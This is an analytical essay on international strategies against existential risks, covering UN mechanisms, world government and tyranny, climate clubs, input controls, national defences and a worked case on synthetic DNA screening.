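The 2022 essay *What if states don't listen?* proposes new institutions and offences as starting points for debate. An independent UN unit would investigate worrying technologies and send teams across the world. The secretary-general could also use a special legal mechanism to investigate such technologies and recommend sanctions to the Security Council.

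The essay does not explain what would happen if a state refused to admit the investigators. Without a right of entry, they would have the same trouble as WHO's team in Wuhan. States could grant that right in a treaty, but the states of most concern might not join. Any permanent member of the Security Council could also veto action on the secretary-general's recommendations.

The essay also proposes a Universal Declaration against Extinction, modelled on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A declaration is easier to adopt than a treaty because it does not bind anyone. The 1948 declaration nevertheless led to two binding treaties, which took effect in 1976. At the same pace, a declaration against extinction adopted in 2027 would lead to binding law in 2055.

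Criminal law could bypass governments by holding individuals responsible. The essay cites the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, where the judges ruled that people have international duties that override obedience to their own state. The essay suggests extending this principle to people who increase existential risk. A scientist or company director might refuse to join a forbidden project, even one their government wanted, if joining meant they could never travel abroad without fear of arrest.

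The essay's modern examples are less encouraging. The International Criminal Court has pursued Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, Uhuru Kenyatta of Kenya and the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, but of the three it has convicted only Lubanga. Several governments let Bashir visit without arresting him while he was president, and the prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in 2014 for lack of evidence. The United States, China and Russia do not belong to the Court, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its prosecutor and several of its judges.

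A law against existential risk would also have to punish people before the disaster happened. The Court's members agreed in 2017 to make the use of biological weapons a war crime, but a trial after the release of an extinction-level virus would come too late. Prosecutors would need a precisely defined offence that comes earlier, such as making a listed virus without a licence. A vague offence of "increasing existential risk" could frighten researchers into hiding laboratory accidents, which other countries need to hear about quickly.

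### Security Council rules for every state

The UN Security Council can make rules for states that have never individually agreed to them. In *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2018) describes this as in effect a legislative power and notes that states' duties under the UN Charter override their duties under other treaties. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council used this power in Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to adopt a detailed list of measures against terrorism.

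Resolution 1540, which the Council passed unanimously in April 2004, applied the same method to weapons of mass destruction. A few months earlier, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution requires every state to:

- refuse all support to terrorists and other non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid these groups to make, acquire or use such weapons;
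- keep account of dangerous materials, protect them, and control their export.

The resolution also bound the states outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which closed a gap left by treaties. Pakistan, one of those states, was then on the Council and voted for the resolution, but objected that fifteen states should not legislate for everyone else.

By 2022, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the Council's committee at least one report on what they had done. Many passed new export controls or criminal laws, sometimes with foreign help. But these laws may have little effect in a country without trained customs officers, and the committee has found more gaps in the protection of biological materials than of nuclear ones. The committee does not investigate or punish violations. Terrorists had never used a nuclear weapon before the resolution passed in 2004 and have not used one since,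 so it is hard to tell how much the resolution helped.

The Security Council's permanent members could all support Resolution 1540 because it did not restrict their own weapons. Under its terms, the rights of parties to the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties do not change. China also got the drafters to remove a reference to intercepting ships. The precedent is therefore useful mainly against dangerous private activity. For example, the Council could order every state to require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. It could hardly use the same method to limit AI while the United States rejects international control.

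### The responsibility to protect

A more radical idea is that a government can lose its right to be left alone by failing in its duties. After the massacres in Rwanda and the Balkans in the 1990s, Canada sponsored a commission on when outsiders should intervene. Its 2001 report redefined sovereignty as a responsibility to protect people from catastrophe. Under its proposal, other states could step in if a government could not or would not protect its people, with military force as a last resort.

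UN members accepted a narrower version in 2005. It covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and leaves any use of force to the Security Council. In 2008 France wanted to invoke the doctrine when Burma's military government refused foreign aid after a cyclone. Luban recounts that China, Russia and South Africa led the opposition, arguing that this would violate Burma's sovereignty. A government that hid an epidemic or tolerated a reckless laboratory would probably fall outside the doctrine too.

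The Council invoked the responsibility to protect when it authorised force in Libya in March 2011. Muammar Gaddafi's army was advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi, and he had threatened to show its defenders no mercy. Ten members voted for the resolution, and Russia, China and three others abstained. *What if states don't listen?* says the resolution deemed Libya not to be sovereign, but the resolution's text reaffirmed the Council's commitment to Libya's sovereignty.

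NATO's bombing stopped the advance within days but continued for seven months, until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. NATO governments argued that civilians could not be safe while he ruled, but in 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the operation had drifted into a policy of regime change. Libya later fell into another civil war.

Russia and China accused NATO of exceeding its mandate in Libya, and between October 2011 and May 2014 they vetoed four resolutions on Syria. Russia also had an ally and a naval base to protect in Syria, so it might have used its veto anyway. Both countries had already resisted the doctrine over Burma, but the Libyan intervention gave them an argument that many other governments found convincing. The Council later invoked the responsibility to protect when it authorised force in Mali and the Central African Republic, where the authorities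 had asked for help.

Luban would separate the idea from military intervention. He proposes a "responsibility to humanity", under which each state must consider the interests of outsiders and cooperate against cross-border threats to peace. The usual response to a violation would be legal and political. He borrows the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti's comparison of a modern state to a small flat in a crowded building, whose owner cannot ignore the neighbours.

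Benvenisti applies his principle only where a state can help outsiders without any loss to its people. Luban would ask for short-term sacrifices as well, because today's citizens and their grandchildren also need protection from these threats. He admits that each state would still be tempted to free ride and that overcoming this would take "great ingenuity" in designing institutions, but he doesn't attempt a design.

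### Objections to restricting sovereignty

The strongest states could exempt themselves from such limits. *What if states don't listen?* replies that powerful countries have sometimes obeyed international rules, citing mainly the WTO. According to the essay, the United States has lost nearly half its WTO cases and China a third, and they have "dished out billions of dollars to small countries". The essay attributes their obedience to a general acceptance of free trade.

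The WTO example is partly wrong, because a WTO ruling does not normally award money. If the losing state does not change its policy, the winner may raise its own tariffs in return, but a small country's tariffs do little harm to a much larger economy. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against the United States over online gambling in 2005 and later gained the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. More than 15 years later, it was still asking for a settlement.

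The system had also broken down by the time the essay appeared. Appointments to the WTO's appeals body need every member's agreement, and the United States had blocked new ones. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear new cases. A losing country can now stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the body cannot hear the appeal. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute, but the United States has not joined it.

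The WTO still partly supports the essay's view. Its appeals system worked for more than twenty years, and the United States changed several policies after losing. A great power may accept defeats when each is small and it expects to gain from the system overall. Being ordered to give up its best weapons or its lead in AI would be a much larger loss, and the WTO's history suggests the power would disable the court first.

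If great powers escape enforcement, it may fall mainly on weak states. The essay's author, who comes from a country harmed by American intervention, takes this objection seriously but argues that selective justice is better than none when the danger is extinction. This argument could hold for a virus, which might come from any country, but it is less convincing for nuclear war or advanced AI, where the most dangerous states are also the hardest to punish. Selective enforcement can also make weak states want stronger weapons. The author doubts that talk of weapons of mass destruction would win as much support for an intervention as it did over Iraq, but the later strikes on Iran show that such interventions remain possible.

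Powers granted for one purpose can also spread to others. The essay concedes that this is likely in biotechnology, where limits could affect much of the economy, but says it is less of a problem with narrow bans on weapons. It notes that states already accept limits on profitable activities, as in the Arms Trade Treaty. That treaty binds only the states that join it, so it is a poor guide to rules imposed on states that refuse them. A closer comparison is Libya, where a mandate to protect civilians helped to bring down a government.

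New restrictions may also drive dangerous work into hiding. The essay answers that every existing restriction has this effect, and that catching a couple of countries "red-handed" might deter the rest. But catching violators deters others only if the violators are punished, and North Korea went on to build a bomb after inspectors caught it misreporting its plutonium. If violators are exposed but not punished, other governments may learn to hide their work better.

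Finally, the whole aim may be unattainable. The essay argues that if research shows restrictions on sovereignty to be essential, their difficulty is no reason to reject them outright. This justifies studying the question, but not spending most of a limited budget on it, because the restrictions could be both essential and impossible. One reader called the essay's answers on this point "sort of hand-wavy".

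The essay says it is not calling for a world government, and points out that human rights law and the rules of war developed without one. Some philosophers and political scientists think the greatest dangers will eventually require something close to a world government.

### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the best-known argument for much stronger global authority. It can be set out in five steps:

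1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.
2. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop every small group from committing a terrible crime, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have very varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation if they could.
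3. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually find it. Civilisation will then almost certainly suffer devastation unless the world has left this condition.
4. There are four possible defences: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing the world far more effectively.
5. The first two offer only limited protection, so a general defence requires the last two.

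Bostrom illustrates the danger with an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could ban such common materials, and even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would want to.

Persuasion would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation would reduce the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to do so with a new technology. The number might be one or many thousands. If it could lie anywhere across three to six tenfold ranges, each equally likely, halving the number of willing people would cover only about 0.3 of one range, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. That is 10 per cent of three ranges or 5 per cent of six.

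Policing would therefore have to stop nearly everyone who tried. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that software monitors constantly. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. A state that refused to watch its citizens could become a base for attacks on all the others, so every state would have to take part.

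Surveillance of individuals would not restrain governments. Other dangerous technologies might give states a strong reason to attack first, or give millions of people a reason to take slightly harmful actions that together cause disaster. Bostrom argues that only effective global governance could reliably solve these problems of cooperation between states.

The argument is conditional. Bostrom leaves open whether a black ball exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. His threshold for devastation is also well below extinction. The death of 15 per cent of humanity would count, as would the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, but might not recover from a surveillance system controlled by people who abuse it. Bostrom acknowledges that his remedies have serious drawbacks, but deliberately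 does not discuss those drawbacks in the paper.

For some inventions, the surveillance would also have to exist before anyone made the discovery, so governments would have to build it without knowing whether they needed it. A long period without a disaster could mean either that the surveillance was working or that it was unnecessary.

### Will a world authority come anyway?

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that some kind of world authority is likely in the long run and would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. They mean institutions that can settle disputes, make war much less likely and help states cooperate. These might form a world state or a closely connected union like the European Union. They draw on three theories:

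- **Fear of nuclear weapons.** Daniel Deudney argues that states will need a shared system of control to survive. The system would restrain nuclear weapons by requiring several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use them.
- **The desire for recognition.** Alexander Wendt argues that peoples will keep struggling until others recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee this recognition. He guesses that one will form within about 200 years.
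- **Trade and democracy.** Liberal theorists expect commerce, international institutions and democratic government to strengthen one another until war becomes almost impossible.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that world unity would reduce extinction risk very much. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so by his reasoning a world government would have only about 20 times as much incentive to protect humanity as the United States does. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending arms races and wars between great powers. This is a good answer, because rivalry gives governments a reason to create dangers as well as to neglect them.

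Jebari and Adler make a weaker case that such an authority is likely. They cite the growth of world trade from about 25 per cent of economic output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022, but the figure had already reached about 60 per cent in 2008. Freedom House, an American research group, recorded a decline in political freedom worldwide every year from 2006 to 2024. The political scientist John Mearsheimer objects that powerful states use international institutions to serve their own interests, and that oceans prevent any one state from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler cite longer-range weapons in reply to the point about oceans, but leave the one about institutions to other scholars.

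A world authority could also arrive too late. Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the risk stayed the same in the next century and the authority took Wendt's 200 years to appear, the chance of a catastrophe before then would be 1 − (5/6)², or about 31 per cent. Trying to unite the world sooner by conquest could start the war that the authority was meant to prevent.

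### The risk of permanent tyranny

Jebari and Adler consider only extinction, so their argument leaves out the risk of a world authority that keeps humanity alive but enslaved. A tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008).

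Caplan argues that a totalitarian state can survive its founder only if the next leaders still believe in the system, and in the past they often have not. Stalin's successors ended his mass terror, and Mao's opened China to foreign trade. Rival states help cause this loss of faith. In a post on Econlib (2005), Caplan explained that a totalitarian state must either fall dangerously behind freer countries or let its future leaders learn from them, which may demoralise those leaders.

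A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to catch up with and no foreign army to defeat it, and its citizens could not compare their lives with those of people elsewhere. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger, and believes that seeking it as a defence against global catastrophes may bring about something worse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people harmed by a world government would have nowhere to move to.

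The surveillance system Bostrom describes would make matters worse because it could catch people planning a protest as well as people building a bomb. His safeguards include hiding people's identities and monitoring the officers who watch them. A government that controlled the system could remove these safeguards, and no outside power could object.

Caplan's 5 per cent, which he calls a product of "complexity and guesswork", covers all possible futures, including those in which no world government forms. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one will form, the chance that it becomes a lasting tyranny is 5 ÷ 20, or one in four. If a world government is 80 per cent likely, as someone persuaded by Jebari and Adler might think, the chance is about one in sixteen.

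Whether a world authority would be worth that danger depends on how great the other risks are. Suppose it exists for the next thousand years and halves the risk of extinction in each century. Suppose also that a lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction and could not happen without such an authority. The table gives the chance that humanity avoids both.

| Extinction risk per century without the authority | No authority | Authority, 1 in 16 chance of tyranny | Authority, 1 in 4 chance of tyranny |
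|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | 39% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 89% | 71% |

If the risk is as high as Ord estimates, the authority improves humanity's prospects even with a one-in-four chance of tyranny, but if the risk is 1 per cent a century, the authority makes them slightly worse at best. People who agree about the danger of tyranny may therefore disagree about world government because they disagree about how likely extinction is.

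Deudney's plan would make a tyranny harder to establish than it would be under a world state with one army. The plan would divide control of nuclear weapons among several bodies, so that no single ruler could seize it, and would leave states with their own governments. But each body could then block action by the others, as the permanent members of the Security Council can now.

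## Strategies that need fewer states to agree

Every proposal to limit what states may refuse, including Deudney's, needs the strongest states to accept it first. Other strategies leave states free to refuse but aim to put those that do at a disadvantage or make their refusals harmless. A group of states can penalise outsiders, and the few states that supply an essential input can withhold it. Any state can build defences at home, and one with a large market can set conditions for selling there.

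### Clubs that penalise outsiders

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) first estimates the effect of free riding. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world's economy that counts only the harm at home will charge its emitters about $2.50 a tonne. Given the actual sizes of countries, the world's average price would be about $3, or 12 per cent of the efficient price.

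Voluntary agreements barely improve on this. In a simple version of the model with identical countries, no group larger than three is stable, because each new member raises the price the group should charge, which gives every member more reason to leave.

Members of Nordhaus's club would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the carbon emitted in making them. He works through the United States' decision about whether to join, assuming a carbon price of $25 and that the other rich countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

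| | No tariff: join | No tariff: stay out | 4% tariff: join | 4% tariff: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of tariffs | 0 | 0 | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | −1.2 | 7.0 | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States gains $8.2 billion a year by staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion by joining if there is one. Most sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, but a large buyer can profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. Members would therefore have a reason to impose the tariff as threatened.

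Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on a model of 15 countries and regions. With no tariff, none of them joined the club. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent brought in all of them and cut emissions by 18 per cent. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to get more than 90 per cent of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff left some regions outside. Higher carbon prices require higher tariffs because deep cuts cost far more than shallow ones, while the loss from a given tariff doesn't grow with the carbon price.

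These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. But the WTO can change its basic rule of equal treatment only if every member accepts the change, so the club would need the consent of the countries it was meant to pressure. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) argues that existing law would permit a club that accepted any country's own method of reaching the climate goal, though it concedes that the legal questions are unsettled.

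In *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, Hagen and Schneider assume that countries outside a climate club can retaliate against the club's tariffs with their own. In their model, retaliation breaks up a club below a certain size, but a larger club can still grow. They conclude that both Europe and the United States would have to be members.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, also allow retaliation but are more hopeful. They looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join:

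| Founders | Highest carbon price per tonne | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

The best possible worldwide carbon tax would cut emissions by 41 per cent in the same model, so the largest founding group achieves about two-thirds of that reduction. Since every country joins, none has to pay the tariffs.

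The two teams disagree about whether Europe could start alone, but both find that the size of the founding group matters greatly. Iverson (2024) proposes making it easier to join by asking less of reluctant countries. The United States and the European Union would set a carbon price, and other countries would have to charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. In his model, this achieves about a third of the efficient cut in emissions.

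In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, outsiders retaliate only with the tariffs that most benefit their own economies. A government that wants to destroy the club may accept losses to do so, and it can also retaliate in other ways, as the American threats over the shipping levy showed.

High tariffs imposed for other reasons also weaken the threat. In November 2026 the US trade office proposed tariffs of 15 to 35 per cent on certain manufactured goods from the European Union and a dozen other economies, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026). If the United States later joined a climate club, an extra 3 per cent tariff would matter less to exporters already paying that much.

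A club suits a problem like climate change, where members who produce most of the emissions can prevent most of the harm, but it is a poor fit for a weakest-link problem, where one outsider can still cause the disaster. Nordhaus's model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which he expected to make coalitions less stable. A small tariff would also do little to deter a government that thought it needed a forbidden weapon to survive.

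### Control of a scarce input

A club has to attract members, but control of an essential input may need only the few governments whose companies supply it. Ozone negotiators could concentrate on a few dozen factories, and American chip controls rely on a handful of allies. The strategy works best under five conditions:

- Nobody can create the danger without the input or an easy substitute for it.
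- The governments of all the main suppliers agree to restrict it.
- They can distinguish dangerous buyers from ordinary ones, or can afford to refuse both.
- Dangerous buyers do not already have enough.
- The scarcity lasts until something better is ready.

American and British officials tried to control the supply of uranium. By the end of 1945 they had secured most of the world's known high-grade ore, which partly explains why General Groves expected the Soviet Union to take a long time to build a bomb. But the Soviet Union used uranium captured in Germany, mined more in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, and worked poorer deposits at home, and it tested a bomb in less than four years. The ore had seemed scarce partly because few people had looked hard for it.

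A shortage can also last longer at one stage of production than at another. China mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, when it restricted exports in 2010. Higher prices led mines elsewhere to reopen, and China's share of mining fell to less than two-thirds by 2019. But it kept about 90 per cent of the refining, which other countries found harder to replace. New export controls in 2025 helped China win trade concessions from the United States. A government choosing what to restrict should therefore look for the stage that rivals would take longest to rebuild.

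Better methods can also end a scarcity. Suppose a dangerous project needs 1,000 units of an input and smugglers can obtain 50 a year, so the project would have to wait 20 years. If researchers halve the amount needed every two years, the wait falls to less than four and a half years, even at the same rate of smuggling. Input controls can therefore delay a project, but the delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare a defence or negotiate an agreement.

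### Defences that need nobody's permission

In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept infected ships away without relying on any other country's cooperation. Nobody there died in that year's influenza pandemic, but in neighbouring Western Samoa, where an infected ship had docked, the disease killed about a fifth of the population.

Few countries can close themselves off so completely, but most can buy some protection, such as vaccines. In the main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, which had about 43,000 participants, eight people who received the vaccine fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 who received a placebo. The American programme that supported several vaccines had cost roughly $18 billion by the end of 2020.

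The weakness of vaccines is that they take time to develop. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome became public. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to reduce the wait to 100 days. Yet if cases kept doubling every week, they would increase about 20,000-fold in that time, so people would need other protection until a vaccine was ready.

Masks can provide some protection. A randomised trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages raised mask-wearing from about 13 to 42 per cent and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9 per cent. The effect was modest, but more than half the people in villages given masks still did not wear them properly. Reusable respirators fit more closely, and half-mask models are rated under American safety rules as letting through no more than a tenth of airborne contaminants. Respirators for 30 million essential workers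 would cost $1.2 billion at $40 each, and might keep food, water and electricity supplies going during an epidemic much worse than COVID-19.

Early detection gives people time to put on masks. In late 2021 an American programme tested volunteers arriving at four airports and detected BA.3, an Omicron variant, 43 days before anyone else reported it in North America. The countries where the travellers had boarded did not have to report anything. But a test for a known virus would miss a new one, so a general warning system would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more.

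Food reserves protect against a different disaster, in which smoke from a nuclear war or dust from a volcano ruins harvests for years. An adult eating 2,100 calories a day needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year. At $250 a tonne, a five-year supply for a country of 10 million would cost about $2.75 billion, plus storage. Finland already keeps at least six months of grain. The whole world could not do this quickly, because five years of food for everyone would take about three times the annual cereal harvest.

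Islands that grow more food than their people eat could serve as refuges. New Zealand is an obvious candidate, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its farmers would struggle to run their machinery if diesel imports stopped. A refuge would need fuel, spare parts and medicines as well as distance from the disaster.

One state could deflect an asteroid for everybody, and the United States has already tested how. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no threat, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The mission cost a little over $300 million, though deflecting a large asteroid would be harder.

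Governments can also organise this work better at home. The Lowy Institute's *Existential risk is a whole-of-society challenge* lists proposals including a parliamentary commissioner in New Zealand and a national extreme risks institute in Britain. Such offices might identify a missing food reserve, but the reserve would still need funding.

Some defences make other states less safe, or make them feel less safe. A country with good missile defences might be more willing to attack, so its rivals may build more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union limited these defences by treaty in 1972 for that reason. Respirators and grain stores alarm other states much less.

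No current defence would reliably protect people from a hostile AI system more capable than they are, because the system could look for weaknesses in whatever they built. A refuge would not help much against a permanent world tyranny. A virus that spread undetected for months could get past border controls and into refuges. Prevention matters more for these dangers, and a state that prepares alone remains exposed to what others do.

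### National laws that reach abroad

A government with a large market can impose rules on foreigners who want to sell there. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a 1990 American law began to require double hulls on tankers using the country's ports. Shipowners wanted American business, and inspectors could see the hulls in port. The International Maritime Organization adopted a similar treaty rule in 1992 because many ships would have to change anyway.

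The European Union's carbon border charge has the same basis, but it is harder to check and easier to escape. According to Singh and Agarwal, in *How the European Union's carbon tax works*, a tonne of Indian steel would carry a charge of about €190 at full rates. They cite an Indian research institute's estimate that the charge could cut India's steel exports to Europe by 24 per cent but global steel emissions by only about 1 per cent, because European mills would make more steel to fill the gap.

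The charge does not apply to goods that a country makes and uses at home. This is one reason Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that even well-designed carbon border taxes would remove only 3.4 per cent of the excess emissions that free riding causes. In their model, the threat of tariffs works much better when it pushes governments to tax all their emissions. The European deduction for carbon prices paid abroad encourages this to a small degree, but India's carbon market had not yet begun issuing credits when Business Today's *EU's new carbon tax could hit thousands of Indian MSMEs* described it.

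Large countries outside the EU are already pushing back against its carbon border tax, though importers won't start buying certificates until February 2027. In September 2026 all eleven BRICS members adopted India and China's complaint that the tax is protectionist. On 8 October the US trade office asked American companies what "enforcement action may be appropriate", according to Akin's *USTR Seeks Business Input On The EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026). The Indian Express' *US begins probe into EU's carbon border tax* (2026) notes that such a request is often the first step towards retaliation. American lawmakers have made several proposals for carbon tariffs themselves, according to *Developments in Border Carbon Adjustments in the 119th Congress and Abroad* (Burton, Windorf and Ye, 2026), so American objections are partly to the European version.

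Manfred Kohler, the founder of the Regulatory Institute, has proposed combining global policy with this kind of national enforcement. *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks* (Kohler, 2020), his essay for The Regulatory Review, describes two mechanisms. The first is a treaty under which a qualified majority of experts or member states could declare a risk urgent. Each member would then have to counter the risk on its territory and ask for help if it could not. If a member refused, the others could take "all necessary lawful forms of action" to compel it.

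Kohler admits that existing international law is an obstacle to this treaty. His second device is meant to work before the treaty exists. Whenever states revised an agreement on any subject, they would add a clause letting them suspend their obligations to a member that failed to act against an urgent existential risk. If some members refused the clause, the rest would replace the agreement with a new one. A single major power could start by insisting on the clause in its own agreements, and states that refused could lose more as the clause spread.

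The European Union has tried something similar with human rights. Since the 1990s most of its trade agreements have let it suspend cooperation over serious abuses, but it has mainly used this power against small, poor countries after coups. Kohler's clause would probably have the same bias. It would also let each government judge whether another had failed to act, which would give governments an excuse to abandon trade promises. And replacing a useful agreement to get the clause could be reckless, because a new nuclear treaty without Russia or China would be worse than the present one.

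The clause could still help get states that depend on trade to meet modest demands, such as licensing dangerous laboratories. Its main advantage is that a government could begin adding it now, without waiting for Kohler's treaty.

### Choosing a strategy: synthetic DNA

A government deciding among these strategies can ask four questions:

1. How many states could defeat the remedy by refusing?
2. What would each of them gain by refusing?
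3. How much can outsiders observe without entering those states?
4. How much protection would the same money buy from a remedy that needs no consent?

Screening synthetic DNA is a useful example because governments are still deciding how to require it. Laboratories send a genetic sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it back. Canadian scientists announced in 2017 that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA that cost about $100,000. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of known germs and toxins, checks who the customer is, and refuses suspicious requests.

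In the United States, suppliers still screen mostly by choice. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced on 29 January 2026 by the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. The bill went to committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A rival bill in the House supports voluntary standards "without regulation", in the words of the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

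Screening could fail, at least against a persistent attacker, if even one country has a supplier that does not screen orders. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen perfectly and the rest do not screen, an attacker who tries one at random has a 20 per cent chance of getting the DNA, but one who tries five has a 67 per cent chance. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench also weaken screening, because their owners do not have to order each sequence from a supplier. Governments would have to require the manufacturers to build screening into the machines.

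States would gain little by refusing to have their companies screen DNA orders. Those companies might save some money and attract customers who want to avoid scrutiny. A government with a secret weapons programme could make its own DNA, so it would lose nothing by letting its companies screen. Access to the American market might therefore be enough to persuade most foreign suppliers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the Cotton bill would cover every supplier with American customers, but it would not cover a foreign company that had none.

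Outsiders can place test orders to check much of a supplier's screening without entering its country. In 2023 researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The Cotton bill includes tests of this kind. Test orders from abroad would not expose a supplier that screened foreign orders carefully but did not screen domestic ones.

Screening can also miss dangerous sequences. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the database, or help someone split it into harmless-looking pieces. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that screening software missed many redesigned toxins. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work. The U.S. Senate bill describes screening as a "stopgap".

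Respirators and early detection would help against attacks that screening missed, as well as natural outbreaks and weapons made by states. They cost more than screening and would work only after somebody had released a germ. Since screening is fairly cheap, a government could reasonably pay for both. The United States could start without a treaty by requiring screening from everyone who sells to its laboratories, and negotiate later with the countries whose suppliers the rule didn't cover.
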